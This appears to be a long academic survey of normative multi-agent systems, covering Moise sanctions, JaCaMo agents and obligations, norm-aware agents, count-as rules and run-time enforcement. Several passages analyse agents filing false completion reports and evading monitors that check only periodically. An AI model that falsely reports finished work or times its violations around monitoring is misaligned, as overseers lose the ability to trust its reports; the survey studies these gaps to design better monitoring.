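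When Bob takes mission ms, he commits to a goal called "sanction" but does not yet punish anyone. The general norm about goals can then oblige him to achieve that goal. The specification doesn't define the sanction, and norm n4 doesn't identify the offender, so Bob has to find out from the board that it was Carol. If Alice had been late as well, Bob would still have a single obligation, because the interpreter treats obligations with the same agent, reason and goal as one.

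Rewarding and sanctioning belong to a separate monitoring scheme, which is well formed only when each mission has at least one agent. Bob has taken mission mr, but he is not obliged to give Alice her reward on Monday because nobody has taken ms yet. If Carol had been punctual, the obligation would never have arisen. Setting the minimum number of agents to zero for both missions would solve this.

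If Bob does nothing, the board displays his unfulfilled obligation at hour 27 and the process stops, because none of the six norms is triggered by a violation of n4. The designer could add a norm that obliges a second editor to sanction Bob, but that editor might also do nothing. In the terms of Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, this specification ends the regress by ignoring violations at the second level. In exchange, Bob has three hours to ask Carol what happened before he decides what to do.

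### Sanctions in the current language

On GitHub, the project's account, moise-lang, documents a newer version of NPL, in which an obligation has the form

obligation(who, while, what, deadline)

A "while" condition has replaced the reason. In the 2010 version, an obligation stayed active only as long as the condition that created it remained true. A designer can now set the two conditions separately, for instance by writing that a buyer must pay once the goods arrive and for as long as the contract is in force. The deadline can also be an event, such as "before the room is full", instead of a time.

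Sanctions now have their own construct, the sanction rule. A norm can list sanction rules for each way an obligation may end: fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive. If its condition is true, a rule produces a fact that names an agent and a sanction. In the paper-writing example, the designer could attach a rule to n2 so that Carol's missed deadline immediately produces the fact that she owes a fine of 50 euros. A rule attached to the fulfilled state could give Alice a bonus.

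The interpreter only produces this fact. According to the documentation, carrying out the sanction is up to an agent or the environment. If the system holds a deposit from Carol, an artifact could deduct the fine as soon as the fact appears. Otherwise, an agent has to collect the money. The fact also has no deadline, so if nobody collects, no obligation becomes unfulfilled. In the 2010 version, Bob's inaction at least appeared on the board. A designer can make it visible again by adding a norm that obliges Bob to collect the fine within three hours.

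Sanction rules also move some of the judgement from the agents back into the program. Under n4, Bob decided what Carol deserved, but with a sanction rule the designer decides this in advance and Bob chooses only whether to carry out the sanction.

### Reputation as a sanction

Even when Bob is unreliable, the other members can react to Carol's conduct if they know about it. Hübner, Vercouter and Boissier (2008), in *Instrumenting Multi-Agent Organisations with Artifacts to Support Reputation Processes*, proposed an artifact that publishes an evaluation of each agent. Boissier and Hübner include it in ORA4MAS as the ReputationBoard and describe it as an indirect sanction with long-term effects. They distinguish the published evaluation from reputation, which is what the members of a group say to one another about an agent. Members can base what they say on the published evaluation.

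The board calculates three numbers between 0 and 1 for each agent:

- Obedience o is the share of its obliged goals that the agent achieved.
- Pro-activeness p is the number of goals it achieved without being obliged to, divided by the number of goals times the number of schemes in the specification.
- Results r is the share of the schemes it committed to that ended successfully.

The overall evaluation is a weighted average:

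e = (γo + δp + εr) / (γ + δ + ε)

The designer chooses the weights γ, δ and ε. Suppose Carol was obliged to achieve five goals and achieved four, so o = 0.8. She also achieved one goal voluntarily in an organisation with ten goals and two schemes, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. One of her two papers was finished, so r = 0.5. With equal weights, her evaluation is 1.35 / 3 = 0.45. If obedience counts three times as much as each of the others, it is 2.95 / 5 = 0.59. The board can also calculate the scores for a single role or mission, which would help an editor looking for somebody to collect references.

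If the formula's weights are equal, an agent that fulfils every obligation and belongs only to successful teams, but volunteers for nothing, scores only 2/3. Pro-activeness usually adds little to the score, because its denominator includes all the goals in the organisation, even those that the agent was obliged to achieve or had no permission to pursue.

An agent cannot raise its results score by its own work alone. Boissier and Hübner saw this as an advantage because it gives agents a reason to choose good partners, which the board can help them do. But the score doesn't measure what each agent contributed. If Carol commits to mCol and leaves the writing to Alice, a finished paper raises both their results scores equally. The obedience score should reflect the difference, but agents report their own achievements, so Carol can raise that score too by falsely declaring that she has written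 her sections.

A low score harms an agent only if the other members read the board and prefer agents with better records, and if the agent needs their cooperation and cannot return under a new name. Boissier and Hübner added that a frequent offender might have a better reputation in an organisation where violations are common than it would elsewhere.

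## How a JaCaMo agent receives and acts on an obligation

The Moise boards display an obligation, but each agent's program determines how it responds. JaCaMo lets programmers write both the organisation and the agents on one platform. *Multi-agent oriented programming with JaCaMo* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2013) describes how the platform combines three existing ones: Jason for the agents, CArtAgO for the artifacts they share, and Moise for the organisation.

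Jason is a programming language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, such as the current price in an auction. A goal is a state it wants to bring about, and a plan is a set of steps for reaching a goal or reacting to an event. Once the agent starts a plan, the plan becomes an intention. Researchers call this design a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture.

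CArtAgO connects these agents to their surroundings. When an agent "focuses" on an artifact, the artifact's observable properties appear among the agent's beliefs and change whenever the artifact changes. The artifact's operations become actions the agent can take. ORA4MAS had already turned the Moise boards into artifacts, so a JaCaMo agent takes on a role the same way it places a bid, by triggering an operation.

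### Building a house

The example application is the construction of a house, which Andrea Santi, a co-author of the 2013 paper, also describes in his doctoral thesis. An agent called Giacomo owns a plot and has to hire building companies, each with its own agent. For each task, he creates an auction artifact that shows the task, the most he will pay, the lowest bid so far and the bidder's name. The companies underbid one another until a deadline that only Giacomo knows.

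Slightly simplified, a company's bidding plan looks like this:

```
+currentBid(V)
   : not i_am_winning & my_price(P) & P < V
   <- bid(math.max(V-150, P)).
```

The first line is the event that triggers the plan, the second is the condition for using it, and the third is the action. When the lowest bid changes to V, the company bids 150 below V or its own minimum price P, whichever is higher, if it is not already winning and could work for less than V. A company with a minimum price of 1,500 answers a bid of 1,600 with 1,500. If a rival then bids 1,450, the condition no longer holds and the company stops bidding.

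The auction artifact rejects any bid that is not lower than the current one, so a badly written or dishonest company agent cannot raise the price. Boissier, Bordini and colleagues (2019) observe in *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems* that moving a decision from agents into an artifact can limit the agents' autonomy, which may be useful against malicious agents in an open system.

After the auctions, Giacomo creates a GroupBoard, takes the role of house owner and sends each winner a message asking it to adopt the matching role. The board allows one or two bricklayers and one agent in most other roles. A company cannot act as house owner, but it may be both window fitter and door fitter. These constraints do not depend on who won the auctions, so they would not stop a losing company from taking a role before the winner does.

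The Moise scheme divides the work into ten tasks with time limits. Site preparation may take up to a week, the floors four days and the walls two weeks. The roof, windows and doors follow in parallel, then plumbing, electrical work and exterior painting, also in parallel. Interior painting comes last. If every company uses all its time, the house takes 40 days.

### From the board to the plan

Suppose companyB has won the auction for site preparation, adopted the role and committed to the corresponding mission. The obligation then passes through these steps:

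1. The SchemeBoard finds that site preparation does not have to wait for any earlier task. It creates the obligation `obligation(companyB, achieved(s1, site_prepared), D)`, where s1 is the scheme and D is a date one week after the start.
2. Because companyB has focused on the board, the obligation appears among its beliefs. For Jason, a new belief is an event.
3. Jason looks for plans that match the event and whose conditions hold. JaCaMo supplies a library of such plans, one of which gives the agent the goal `site_prepared`.
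4. The new goal is also an event. Jason finds the plan that companyB's programmer wrote for it and turns that plan into an intention.
5. Jason carries out the intention step by step.
6. When the site is ready, companyB triggers the board's `setGoalAchieved` operation. The board marks the obligation as fulfilled and creates one for the bricklayer to lay the floors.

The lecture slides *Multi-Agent Coordination* (Boissier, 2023) describe the reasoning cycle behind steps 2 to 5. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, reads its messages, handles one event and executes one step of one intention. A company can therefore notice a new obligation while it is still digging.

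A plan covering steps 3 and 6 could be as short as this:

```
+obligation(Me, achieved(Scheme, Goal), Deadline)
   : .my_name(Me)
   <- !Goal;
      setGoalAchieved(Goal).
```

When an obligation that names the agent appears, the agent adopts the goal, as the exclamation mark indicates. Once the plan for that goal has finished, the agent reports the goal as achieved. The plan that responds to the obligation has to check the name because the board also shows the other companies' obligations.

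### The agent's program decides

The board creates the obligation, but it cannot start a plan inside an agent. Boissier and colleagues state that in JaCaMo "agent behaviour is not regimented". The boards can reject requests, such as one for a role that is already full, but each company's own program determines whether it prepares the site. The library of obedient plans is optional. If companyB has no plan that responds to obligations, Jason stores the obligation as a belief and companyB does nothing.

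To make a company selective, a programmer only has to change the condition in the second line of the plan:

```
   : .my_name(Me) & pay(Goal, P) & cost(Goal, C) & P > C
```

The company now works only on tasks that pay more than they cost. It still receives every obligation, and the board displays the same information as before.

In the house example, the companies comply because the designers gave the library to every agent, as Santi notes. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it makes the example resemble a system written by a single team rather than an open one.

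Santi sees the agents' control over their goals as a way to preserve their autonomy. The agents also choose how to achieve each goal, so the designer can change the organisation without changing their code. For example, to have the windows fitted before the roof goes on, the designer edits only the scheme. This works only if the agents adopt the organisation's goals and have plans for achieving them.

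### An agent without a plan

If companyB uses the obedient library but its programmer named the plan `prepare_site` instead of `site_prepared`, Jason finds no plan for the new goal and the goal fails, even though companyB has a plan for the work. Boissier and colleagues assume that programmers use the same names in the organisation and in the agents. They suggest that a shared vocabulary could relax this assumption and note that agents can also acquire plans at run time from another agent or a planning program.

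The GroupBoard does not check whether an agent has the plans its role will require, but the agent can check this itself. In another of Boissier and colleagues' examples, a contractor offers a price only if its plan library contains a plan for the task and the request comes from a friend.

If companyB does not prepare the site, none of the later tasks can start. Once the deadline passes, the platform signals to the agents in the scheme that companyB has not fulfilled its obligation, and any of them may react. Boissier and colleagues show a plan that puts the defaulting agent on a blacklist, which is another artifact, and marks the outstanding goal as satisfied so that the scheme can continue.

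Marking the goal as satisfied lets the scheme continue but makes its record false. In the house example, it would oblige the bricklayer to lay floors on a site that nobody has prepared. Giacomo would have to get the work done some other way before marking the goal. The blacklist, like a published reputation score, affects companyB only if future clients read it.

### A false report

JaCaMo's SchemeBoard still relies on the agents' own reports. If companyB triggers `setGoalAchieved` on the first morning without having done the work, the board creates an obligation for the bricklayer to start, and companyB has a better record than an honest company that finished a day late.

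An agent can make a false report by mistake. With the short plan above, it reports success whenever its plan for the goal finishes, even if the plan didn't have the intended effect. For example, an excavator may complete every movement and still leave the ground uneven. Santi acknowledges that in an unpredictable environment, agents may have to check their beliefs to be sure that an action has worked. To catch false reports, whether made intentionally or by mistake, the organisation would need evidence from the site itself and rules that connect that evidence to the goal.

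### An agent that weighs the sanction

A company may also have a plan for the site but decide that something else matters more. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, call an agent norm-aware if it can consider its goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan. They found this difficult to program in the usual BDI languages, which lack support for reasoning about sanctions and deadlines. They therefore extended the agent language 2APL to create N-2APL, which is not part of JaCaMo.

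In N-2APL, an obligation reaches the agent as

obligation(ι, o, d, s)

which means that agent ι must bring about o before deadline d or suffer sanction s. The agent adopts o as a goal with that deadline, and the importance of avoiding s determines its priority. The programmer supplies a ranking of all goals and sanctions. A "social" agent ranks every obligation above its own goals, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse.

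The agent then looks for a set of plans that it can complete in time. A plan π fits if

ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π)

Here ne(π) is when the plan will next run, et(π) is its total duration, ex(π) is the time already spent on it and dl(π) is its deadline. The programmer can mark plans that need the agent's full attention, and the agent runs only one of these at a time.

Alechina and colleagues use the example of a reviewer with papers to assess and a family emergency. Suppose that at 09:00 the reviewer has two reviews to write, one for a workshop, due at 14:00, and one for a major conference, due at 15:00. Each takes three hours of full attention. The reviewer can meet both deadlines by finishing the workshop review at 12:00 and the conference review at 15:00.

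Now an emergency takes up the time until 11:00. Whichever review the reviewer starts first is ready at 14:00, and the other is late, by two hours if it is the conference review. An agent that always took the earliest deadline first would start with the workshop paper and miss the conference deadline. An N-2APL agent whose programmer ranked the conference's blacklist as worse than the workshop's sanction drops the workshop review and accepts that sanction.

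The agent ranks sanctions without assigning them quantities, and it prefers avoiding one higher-ranked sanction to avoiding any number of lower-ranked ones. It would therefore abandon ten workshop reviews to complete one conference review. Alechina and colleagues show that without this assumption the agent's decision problem becomes intractable, meaning the computation can grow too fast to be practical. They also assume that the agent knows how long each plan will take. Their results are proofs about the language, so they do not show how well such agents would cope when a review takes longer than expected.

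This sort of agent responds to fines differently from the fish seller who compared an expected fine with a gain. Raising a fine from 50 to 80 euros changes the agent's behaviour only if it moves the sanction past another goal in the agent's ranking. The agent also treats the sanction as certain, unless its programmer has ranked it lower to allow for the chance of escaping detection.

An agent incurs a sanction once for missing an obligation, but each time it breaks a prohibition. An author who keeps submitting papers over the page limit has each one rejected, whereas a late reviewer goes on the blacklist only once. After being blacklisted, a reviewer that cares only about sanctions has no reason to finish the review. The conference could give it a reason by adding a second obligation with a later deadline.

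In JaCaMo's house example, the obligation specifies the agent, the goal and the deadline, but no sanction. In Boissier and colleagues' account, the sanction is in a separate norm, as it was for the paper-writing group, and the client has to apply it. To reason like an N-2APL agent, a company would have to find that norm in the specification and estimate whether the client would comply with it.

### Commitments between agents

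The obligations in JaCaMo come from the organisation. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Commitment-based Agent Interaction in JaCaMo+*, extended the platform with promises that agents make to one another. They write a commitment as

C(x, y, s, u)

In a commitment, agent x (the debtor) promises agent y (the creditor) to bring about u if s happens. The debtor itself creates the commitment, usually because it needs something from the creditor. An artifact records all commitments, notifies the agents of relevant changes and can identify violations.

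One example is NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. Suppose a merchant quotes a price of 1,000 for an item. The quotation commits the merchant to send the goods if the customer accepts and to send a receipt if the customer pays. If the customer accepts, it commits to pay once it has the goods. When the goods arrive, this commitment changes from conditional to "detached", which means payment is now due.

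The order of steps is looser than in an electronic institution's scene. The merchant may send the goods before the customer has accepted, and the customer may pay before receiving them. Only some actions depend on earlier ones. The receipt, for example, has no effect before payment. Baldoni and colleagues argue that this flexibility lets agents take unexpected opportunities, because any action is acceptable as long as the agents keep their commitments.

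Baldoni and colleagues treat agents as free to violate their commitments, as in JaCaMo, so a customer who has the goods can still refuse to pay. The customer's commitment in the NetBill example has no deadline. It is violated when the customer cancels it after payment has fallen due, or when it is certain that the customer will never pay. If the customer keeps silent, the commitment could stay detached indefinitely unless the designer adds a time limit.

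Encryption protects the merchant. The customer cannot use the goods until the merchant sends the key, and the merchant sends it only after payment. The auction house at Blanes similarly kept the fish until the buyer paid.

### Who uses JaCaMo now

In January 2026, JaCaMo's website listed version 1.2 as its newest release. The main addition was a command-line tool for creating, running and managing applications. The site's latest dated news was from 2023, though a website can lag behind the code. According to Jason's *Releases* page, the Jason developers had released version 3.2 by June 2024 and offered a pre-release of 3.3. Version 3.2 moved to Java 17 and added early support for packages, which JaCaMo uses. This suggests that JaCaMo is a maintained research platform with infrequent releases.

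JaCaMo's users are mainly researchers and teachers. The 2013 paper had 334 Scopus citations in May 2026, according to the University of Bologna's record. JaCaMo's *Projects* page lists current and past work on agents for the web, robots and small embedded devices, on explaining agents' behaviour, and on agents that reason about moral values. *Evaluating BDI Agents in ROS* compares Jason agents with an equivalent Python program for controlling robots, in navigation and in task auctions.

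Santi describes earlier applications, including a system for allocating rooms in a shared workspace and another, developed with the telecommunications company Orange, for managing networks of city sensors. He tested the room system in a virtual environment with a sudden rise in requests for meetings. The agents reorganised, and the manager of a teaching room switched to managing meetings. The test shows that the parts of JaCaMo work together, but all the agents belonged to the designers and had no reason to disobey.

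MIT Press published a textbook on JaCaMo, *Multi-Agent Oriented Programming*, in 2020, and a Chinese translation followed in 2023. The developers gave four tutorials that year, including one at the European Agent Systems Summer School. Boissier taught JaCaMo in a master's course in autumn 2023. The engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne has used Giacomo's house as a student exercise.

### Language models in Jason and JaCaMo agents

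Recent work has added language models to these agents to translate messages and write plans. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which lets people converse with existing Jason or JaCaMo agents without changing the agents' source code. An intermediary agent first asks the others for the terms they use in their beliefs and plans. When a person types a sentence, a language model classifies it as, for example, a statement or a request. The software finds the agent's closest matching term, and the model then writes a message in the agents' format. If no term is close enough, the person gets a "not understood" notice.

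The Jason agent handles the translated message like any other, so its own plans still determine what it does. But by default it stores a statement as a belief and adopts a request as a goal, so if the model mistakes a remark for a request, the agent may act on it. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that translation can fail. They tried ChatBDI on agent systems written by others, to avoid favouring their own design, and evaluated its translation of natural language into agent messages.

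ChatBDI also depends on a Jason message type that adds a plan to the recipient's library. This is a convenient way to teach an agent to talk, and it could supply companyB with a missing plan for site preparation. However, an agent that accepts plans from strangers lets them change the program that determines whether it complies with its obligations.

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) studied the use of language models to write plans for agents in AgentSpeak(L), the language that Jason extends. In a thesis on the same idea, Battistini used JaKtA, a Jason-like interpreter, to compare the quality of plans from different types of model. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026) is a University of Manchester proposal for a student project on whether such models could provide an alternative to handwritten plans.

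A generated plan could let companyB meet an obligation that its programmer never anticipated. But if the generated plan finished without preparing the site, the short obedience plan would still report success and the SchemeBoard would accept the report.

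## How events in the environment come to count under the rules

JaCaMo's SchemeBoard accepts companyB's false report because it has no access to the building site. Its rules apply to facts such as "the site is prepared" or "the buyer has paid", while agents perform actions such as digging holes and transferring money. A system has to connect these actions to the facts in its rules, and it can enforce a rule about payment only as well as that connection works.

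### Brute facts and institutional facts

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher John Searle. A brute fact, such as the position of a metal disc, is one that physics or chemistry can describe and that holds whatever anybody believes. An institutional fact, such as the disc being a coin, depends on collective agreement. Searle connects the two with constitutive rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Programming Institutional Facts in Multi-Agent Systems* (de Brito, Hübner and Bordini, 2013) gives the example of a priest's ceremony, which counts as a marriage if performed correctly. Constitutive rules differ from rules of conduct, such as traffic rules. *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* points out that people could drive while breaking every traffic rule, whereas the rules of chess create the possibility of playing chess.

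Researchers on multi-agent systems use the term count-as rule for a rule that states when a brute fact, such as an event in the environment, counts as an institutional fact. Suppose that BIGWire, the buyer in the double auction, owes a seller 180 euros. A count-as rule could state that a bank transfer of 180 euros to the seller counts as payment if it quotes the invoice number. Without the number, the same transfer might be a gift, and BIGWire would still owe the money. Philosophers would call a bank balance an institutional fact already, but software can treat any data it receives from the bank's system as brute facts.

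Jones and Sergot used the count-as relation to explain institutional power, such as the power to close a meeting by banging a mallet. In *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers observe that the literature mostly uses count-as rules only to classify things. For example, a rule may classify a passenger without a ticket as an offender. But count-as rules can also let an agent change its legal position by acting, as when a buyer makes a transfer that counts as payment.

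### Institutions made only of messages

AMELI registers only illocutions, which are already institutional acts, so it hardly needs count-as rules. Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher object in *MANET* that communication alone cannot describe everything that happens in a system, and that representing every simple resource as a communicating agent takes a lot of computation. In their model, an institution is a bounded space in the environment that checks the events inside it against its norms. An event's effects stop at the boundary of the space.

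Campos and colleagues added that electronic institutions could not regulate a social system that already exists. Road traffic would be an example, since drivers do not ask a governor before each turn. *Embodied Organizations*, by Piunti, Boissier and colleagues, describes the extension that Campos and colleagues proposed, in which special governors called modellers connect the institution to devices in the environment, and staff agents monitor participants whom the institution does not directly control.

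### One step of a Utrecht program

The language of Dastani and colleagues, an early form of the Utrecht group's organisation language 2OPL, puts the environment inside the program. Their railway station has four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | The passenger is not on the platform, not in the train and has no ticket |
| Effects | `enter` puts the passenger on the platform, `buy_ticket` provides a ticket, `embark` moves the passenger from platform to train |
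| Count-as rules | On the platform without a ticket ⇒ viol1. In the train without a ticket ⇒ viol⊥ |
| Sanction rules | viol1 ⇒ fined10 |

The symbol viol1 marks an ordinary violation, and viol⊥ marks a state that must never occur. When the passenger enters without a ticket, the interpreter does the following:

1. It checks the precondition of `enter`, which is that the passenger is not already on the platform.
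2. It updates the brute facts, so the passenger is now on the platform, still without a ticket.
3. It discards the old institutional facts and applies the count-as rules to the new brute facts until they produce nothing more. The result is viol1.
4. It checks that viol⊥ is not among the results.
5. It applies the sanction rules, which add fined10 to the brute facts.

If the passenger now tries to embark, step 3 produces viol⊥ and the interpreter does not carry out the action. If the passenger first buys a ticket on the platform, viol1 disappears at the next calculation, but the fine remains.

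In this small program, a second offence adds no further fine, because the brute facts form a set and adding fined10 again changes nothing. A real station would have to number its fines or keep a running total.

### Devices that update the boards

Piunti and colleagues keep the environment and the organisation separate and link them with rules. They built their embodied organisations on Jason, CArtAgO and Moise. In their example, a hospital's outpatient room, patients book at a desk artifact and pay at a billing machine, while a Moise scheme lists goals such as "pay visit".

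A count-as rule here reacts to an event in the shared workspace by operating a board. When a patient completes the "pay" operation on the billing machine, the rule marks the goal "pay visit" as achieved on the SchemeBoard, so the patient does not have to report it. Enact rules work in the opposite direction. If the GroupBoard signals too many visitors, one rule disables booking at the desk. If a member of staff fails to send a bill in time, another removes that agent from the hospital workspace.

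Piunti, Ricci and colleagues (2009), in *Embodying Organisations in Multi-agent Work Environments*, wanted agents that know nothing about organisations to be able to take part in them. In the hospital, joining the workspace counts as adopting the role of patient, and adopting the role counts as committing to the patient's mission. This is convenient for a simple program, but it also means that an agent can acquire duties just by entering the workspace. A JaCaMo company, by contrast, adopts its role and commits to its mission through its own actions.

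The hospital's rules respond only to events. In 2013 de Brito and colleagues added rules for states, for example that a class counts as started if more than 30 students and a teacher are in the classroom at 10:00 on a Friday. In their language, the class still counts as started after everybody has left unless the programmer writes another rule to end it. They used the language to rebuild the house-building example and compared it with the original design. The agents' reasoning became simpler, and the environment and the institution did more of the work. The comparison concerns program design, so it gives no evidence about dishonest builders.

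### A token on a table

De Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), in *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, base norms on status functions, which are roles or meanings that an institution assigns to agents, events and states. They call the result a situated artificial institution. A constitutive rule has the form

⟨x, y, t, m⟩

and means that x counts as y once event t has happened and while condition m holds. When m ceases to hold, so does the status, so a class can end without a second rule.

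Their example is a room for managing floods and accidents. The staff signal what they intend to do by placing tagged objects on electronic tables. The mayor must evacuate secure zones, and firefighters must evacuate insecure ones.

| Step | Brute facts | Institutional facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The town centre, with 200 inhabitants, is in the preventive phase. Bob checks in at the mayor's table, and Tom, Jim and Ana at the fire brigade's | The centre is secure, Bob is mayor and the others are firefighters. Bob must evacuate the centre |
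| 2 | Bob places a token at position (2,2) | The centre's evacuation has taken place, and Bob has fulfilled his obligation |
| 3 | The centre has 50 inhabitants, and the phase changes to emergency | The centre is insecure. Tom, Jim and Ana must each evacuate it |
| 4 | Tom places a token and Jim sends a message | Both acts count as evacuation, so Tom and Jim have fulfilled their obligations |
| 5 | The phase returns to preventive | The centre is secure again, and Ana has violated her obligation |

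The norms mention only mayors, firefighters, zones and evacuations, so if the town replaces the tables with a phone app, the designer changes the constitutive rules but not the norms.

### A false report of completion

In an electronic institution, sending a bid message is the act of bidding, so a bid cannot be false. But an agent can report that the goods have left the warehouse when they have not, and the scene still advances.

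A passenger in the Utrecht station cannot pretend to have a ticket, because only the effects written in the program change the facts. But those effects describe what an action is supposed to achieve. If the same language governed Giacomo's building site, a programmer would write that `prepare_site` makes the site prepared. The program would then record the site as prepared even if companyB's excavator finished its work and left the ground uneven.

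The hospital's billing machine is better evidence than a patient's word, because it can withhold completion of the operation until it has the money. For the rule to prevent false reports, the designer must also stop patients from marking the goal on the SchemeBoard themselves. The tablet on which doctors finalise visits can confirm less, because a completed operation there proves only that the doctor used the tablet, not that anyone examined the patient.

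In the crisis room, the token serves as a report, so Bob has fulfilled his obligation at step 2 whether or not anybody has left the town centre. A stricter rule could require the number of inhabitants to reach zero. De Brito and colleagues allow obligations to reach a state, but the state fulfils the obligation for everyone who has it, no matter who brought it about. Ana would then have met her obligation by doing nothing while Tom and Jim emptied the streets. Evidence about the result is harder to fake than evidence about the act, but it doesn't show who deserves the credit, so a designer who needs both has to write rules that check the result and the act.

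### An act outside the monitored environment

None of these designs can respond to an act it does not observe. Dastani and colleagues assume that such acts do not occur and limit their approach to closed systems. In their 2013 language, de Brito and colleagues leave the unobservable part of the environment out of the model and assume that reported events come from successful actions. The 2019 model depends on "reliable interfaces" to the environment.

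When these assumptions fail, an agent can avoid the rules, as a trader at Blanes does by selling privately, or be penalised despite acting honestly. For example, a patient who pays the receptionist in cash creates no event at the billing machine, so the obligation to pay stays unfulfilled. If Tom evacuates the town centre by knocking on doors, he violates his obligation, because the constitutive rules cover only tokens and messages. More sensors would help only if somebody also wrote rules for what they detect.

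Whether the system detects a violation also depends on when the monitor runs. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, compare ways of scheduling it. If the monitor applies the count-as rules after every action, it detects every violation the rules describe, even when the sanction comes later. If it runs independently of the agents, a shopper can take an item from a supermarket without paying and return it before the next check, and the system records nothing. The paper proposes a fairness condition that requires a rule to run eventually if it remains applicable. This guarantees a response to lasting violations, but the monitor can still miss one that is undone before the next check, like the shopper's.

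### An event under two rules

Suppose BIGWire owes the seller 180 euros for goods and another 180 euros on a loan. A single transfer of 180 euros from BIGWire to the seller then matches two count-as rules, one for each debt.

AMELI avoids this problem for messages because, according to d'Inverno and colleagues, a message takes effect only if it fits exactly one pattern. In the formal rules that de Brito and colleagues published in 2013, the first count-as rule to fire removes the event from the queue, so the transfer settles only one debt, and the rules don't determine which. In the 2019 model, one event can have two status functions at once, so a single transfer could settle both debts. The designer could prevent this by adding a condition that a transfer already counting as loan repayment does not count as payment for goods.

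The Utrecht language excludes only outright contradictions. If two count-as rules have contradictory conclusions, their conditions must also contradict each other, so the two rules never apply in the same state. A programmer cannot write both "a passenger with a ticket may board" and "a suspended passenger may not board", because a suspended passenger may have a ticket. The first rule must also require that the passenger is not suspended. The two debts pass this check, since "paid for the goods" and "repaid the loan" do not contradict each other. Chains of rules can still produce a contradiction, and the interpreter then refuses the action that led to it, so a mistake in the rules can block an agent that has done nothing wrong.

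### Proofs and model checking

Dastani and colleagues devised a logic for proving properties of their programs. In it, [ρ]ψ means that ψ holds after every complete run of the actions ρ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so [ρ]⊥ means that no run of ρ can finish. With a minus sign for "not", they prove that nobody can board without a ticket:

−at_platform ∧ −in_train ∧ −ticket → [enter; embark]⊥

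After `enter`, the passenger is on the platform and still has no ticket, because an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. After `embark`, the passenger would be in the train without a ticket. That state contains viol⊥ by the second count-as rule, and an axiom makes viol⊥ impossible, so the sequence cannot finish.

The paper also gives a proof that the logic is sound (it derives only formulas true in every model) and weakly complete (it derives all of them). However, one axiom, as printed in 2008, seems too strong, because it lets an agent perform any action whose precondition holds. A passenger on the platform without a ticket meets the precondition of `embark`, so the axiom implies that he can board, while the proof shows that he cannot. Together they imply that nobody can stand on the platform without a ticket, which is the case the fine was written for. The axiom needs an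 exception for blocked actions. The interpreter's rule contains this exception, so the program does block him.

Aştefănoaei and colleagues wrote the two kinds of guarantee as formulas about time, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

- Regimentation: □¬cond(r). The condition of a blocking rule r never becomes true.
- Enforcement: cond(c) ∧ (cons(c) → cond(s)) → ◇cons(s). If the condition of count-as rule c is true and its conclusion triggers sanction rule s, the sanction eventually follows.

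They found that the language always guarantees regimentation, but not enforcement, because a sanction can cause a new violation. In their example, a driver runs a red light and the system takes the fine from his bank account. This overdraws the account, which breaks the bank's rules and should lead to a further fee. The interpreter does not apply the count-as rules again in that step, so the second violation goes unpunished.

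The remedy is to alternate count-as and sanction rules until nothing changes. This guarantees enforcement, but the process may never end. If a bank charged a new fee for each new level of debt, for example, the interpreter would run forever. Aştefănoaei and colleagues therefore restrict how programmers may write the rules, so that sanctions cannot keep generating new cases.

They also translated the station program into Maude, a language with a model checker, and tested a passenger who plans to enter and embark without buying a ticket. The checker confirmed that the passenger always pays the fine. It found a run in which he boards without a ticket when the blocking rule is off, but none when the rule is on, because he gets stuck on the platform and the run ends. These checks covered one passenger with a plan of two actions, and Aştefănoaei and colleagues left general properties of such systems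 to later work. Both the proof and the model checking assume the brute facts are correct, so neither could detect a faulty ticket gate.

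## How well run-time enforcement worked

The strongest evidence for these systems comes from their designs, which do prevent certain violations. The experiments are few and small. Businesses have run related software, but its agents belonged to the operator or acted for registered customers, so the rules seldom had to withstand hostile outsiders. The systems were little used outside universities.

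### What follows from the design

The evidence that an invalid bid has no effect is strong, though the claim is narrow. AMELI refused BIGWire's demand for 0 units because it is designed to reject invalid bids, so repeating the test with thousands of bids is unnecessary. The formal account by d'Inverno and colleagues and the Utrecht proofs let a reader check the reasoning, but they describe models and cannot rule out a bug in the running program.

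Computer scientists call such a claim a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every auction that opens also closes. Middleware can enforce safety properties by refusing messages, but liveness depends on some agent sending the next message.

The liveness check that Arcos and colleagues built into ISLANDER covers only the specification, so an arc that needs an expert's answer passes even if the running institution has no experts.

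### The dispatcher experiment

Ceballos and colleagues studied what happens when a scene in an electronic institution needs an agent that is absent or busy. The agents in the scene cannot call for help because they can exchange messages only with one another. The existing remedy was to create and staff a new sub-network of scenes each time a process needed private attention. This used a lot of resources and did not help if an agent stopped responding. Likewise, they found that neither Moise nor MadKit had a remedy for a group with too few members.

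The proposed solution was a dispatcher, a staff agent that keeps a list of the agents present and the roles each can play. When a scene lacks an expert, one of its members asks the dispatcher for one. The dispatcher invites suitable agents but cannot order them to take part. If too few accept, it starts new agents, up to a fixed maximum for each type.

The test application audited records in an information repository. A carrier agent takes each new or changed record through the audit, and auditor agents look for faults such as duplicates. If they find one, the carrier opens a correction scene, where an expert reviews the record and its author makes the final decision. Experts and authors would be people in real use, but the experiment replaced them with programs called user agents, which took 2 to 5 seconds as experts and 20 to 25 seconds as authors.

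Every correction scene needed one carrier, one expert and one author, and all three stayed until it ended. A user agent could accept up to three invitations but could work in only one scene at a time. Experts and authors were the same type of program, so they competed for the same limited number of places. Each round fed 50 records into the system under one of three loads:

| | Low | High | Critical |
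|---|---|---|---|
| Time between new records | 40 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Maximum number of carriers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum number of user agents | 10 | 10 | 5 |
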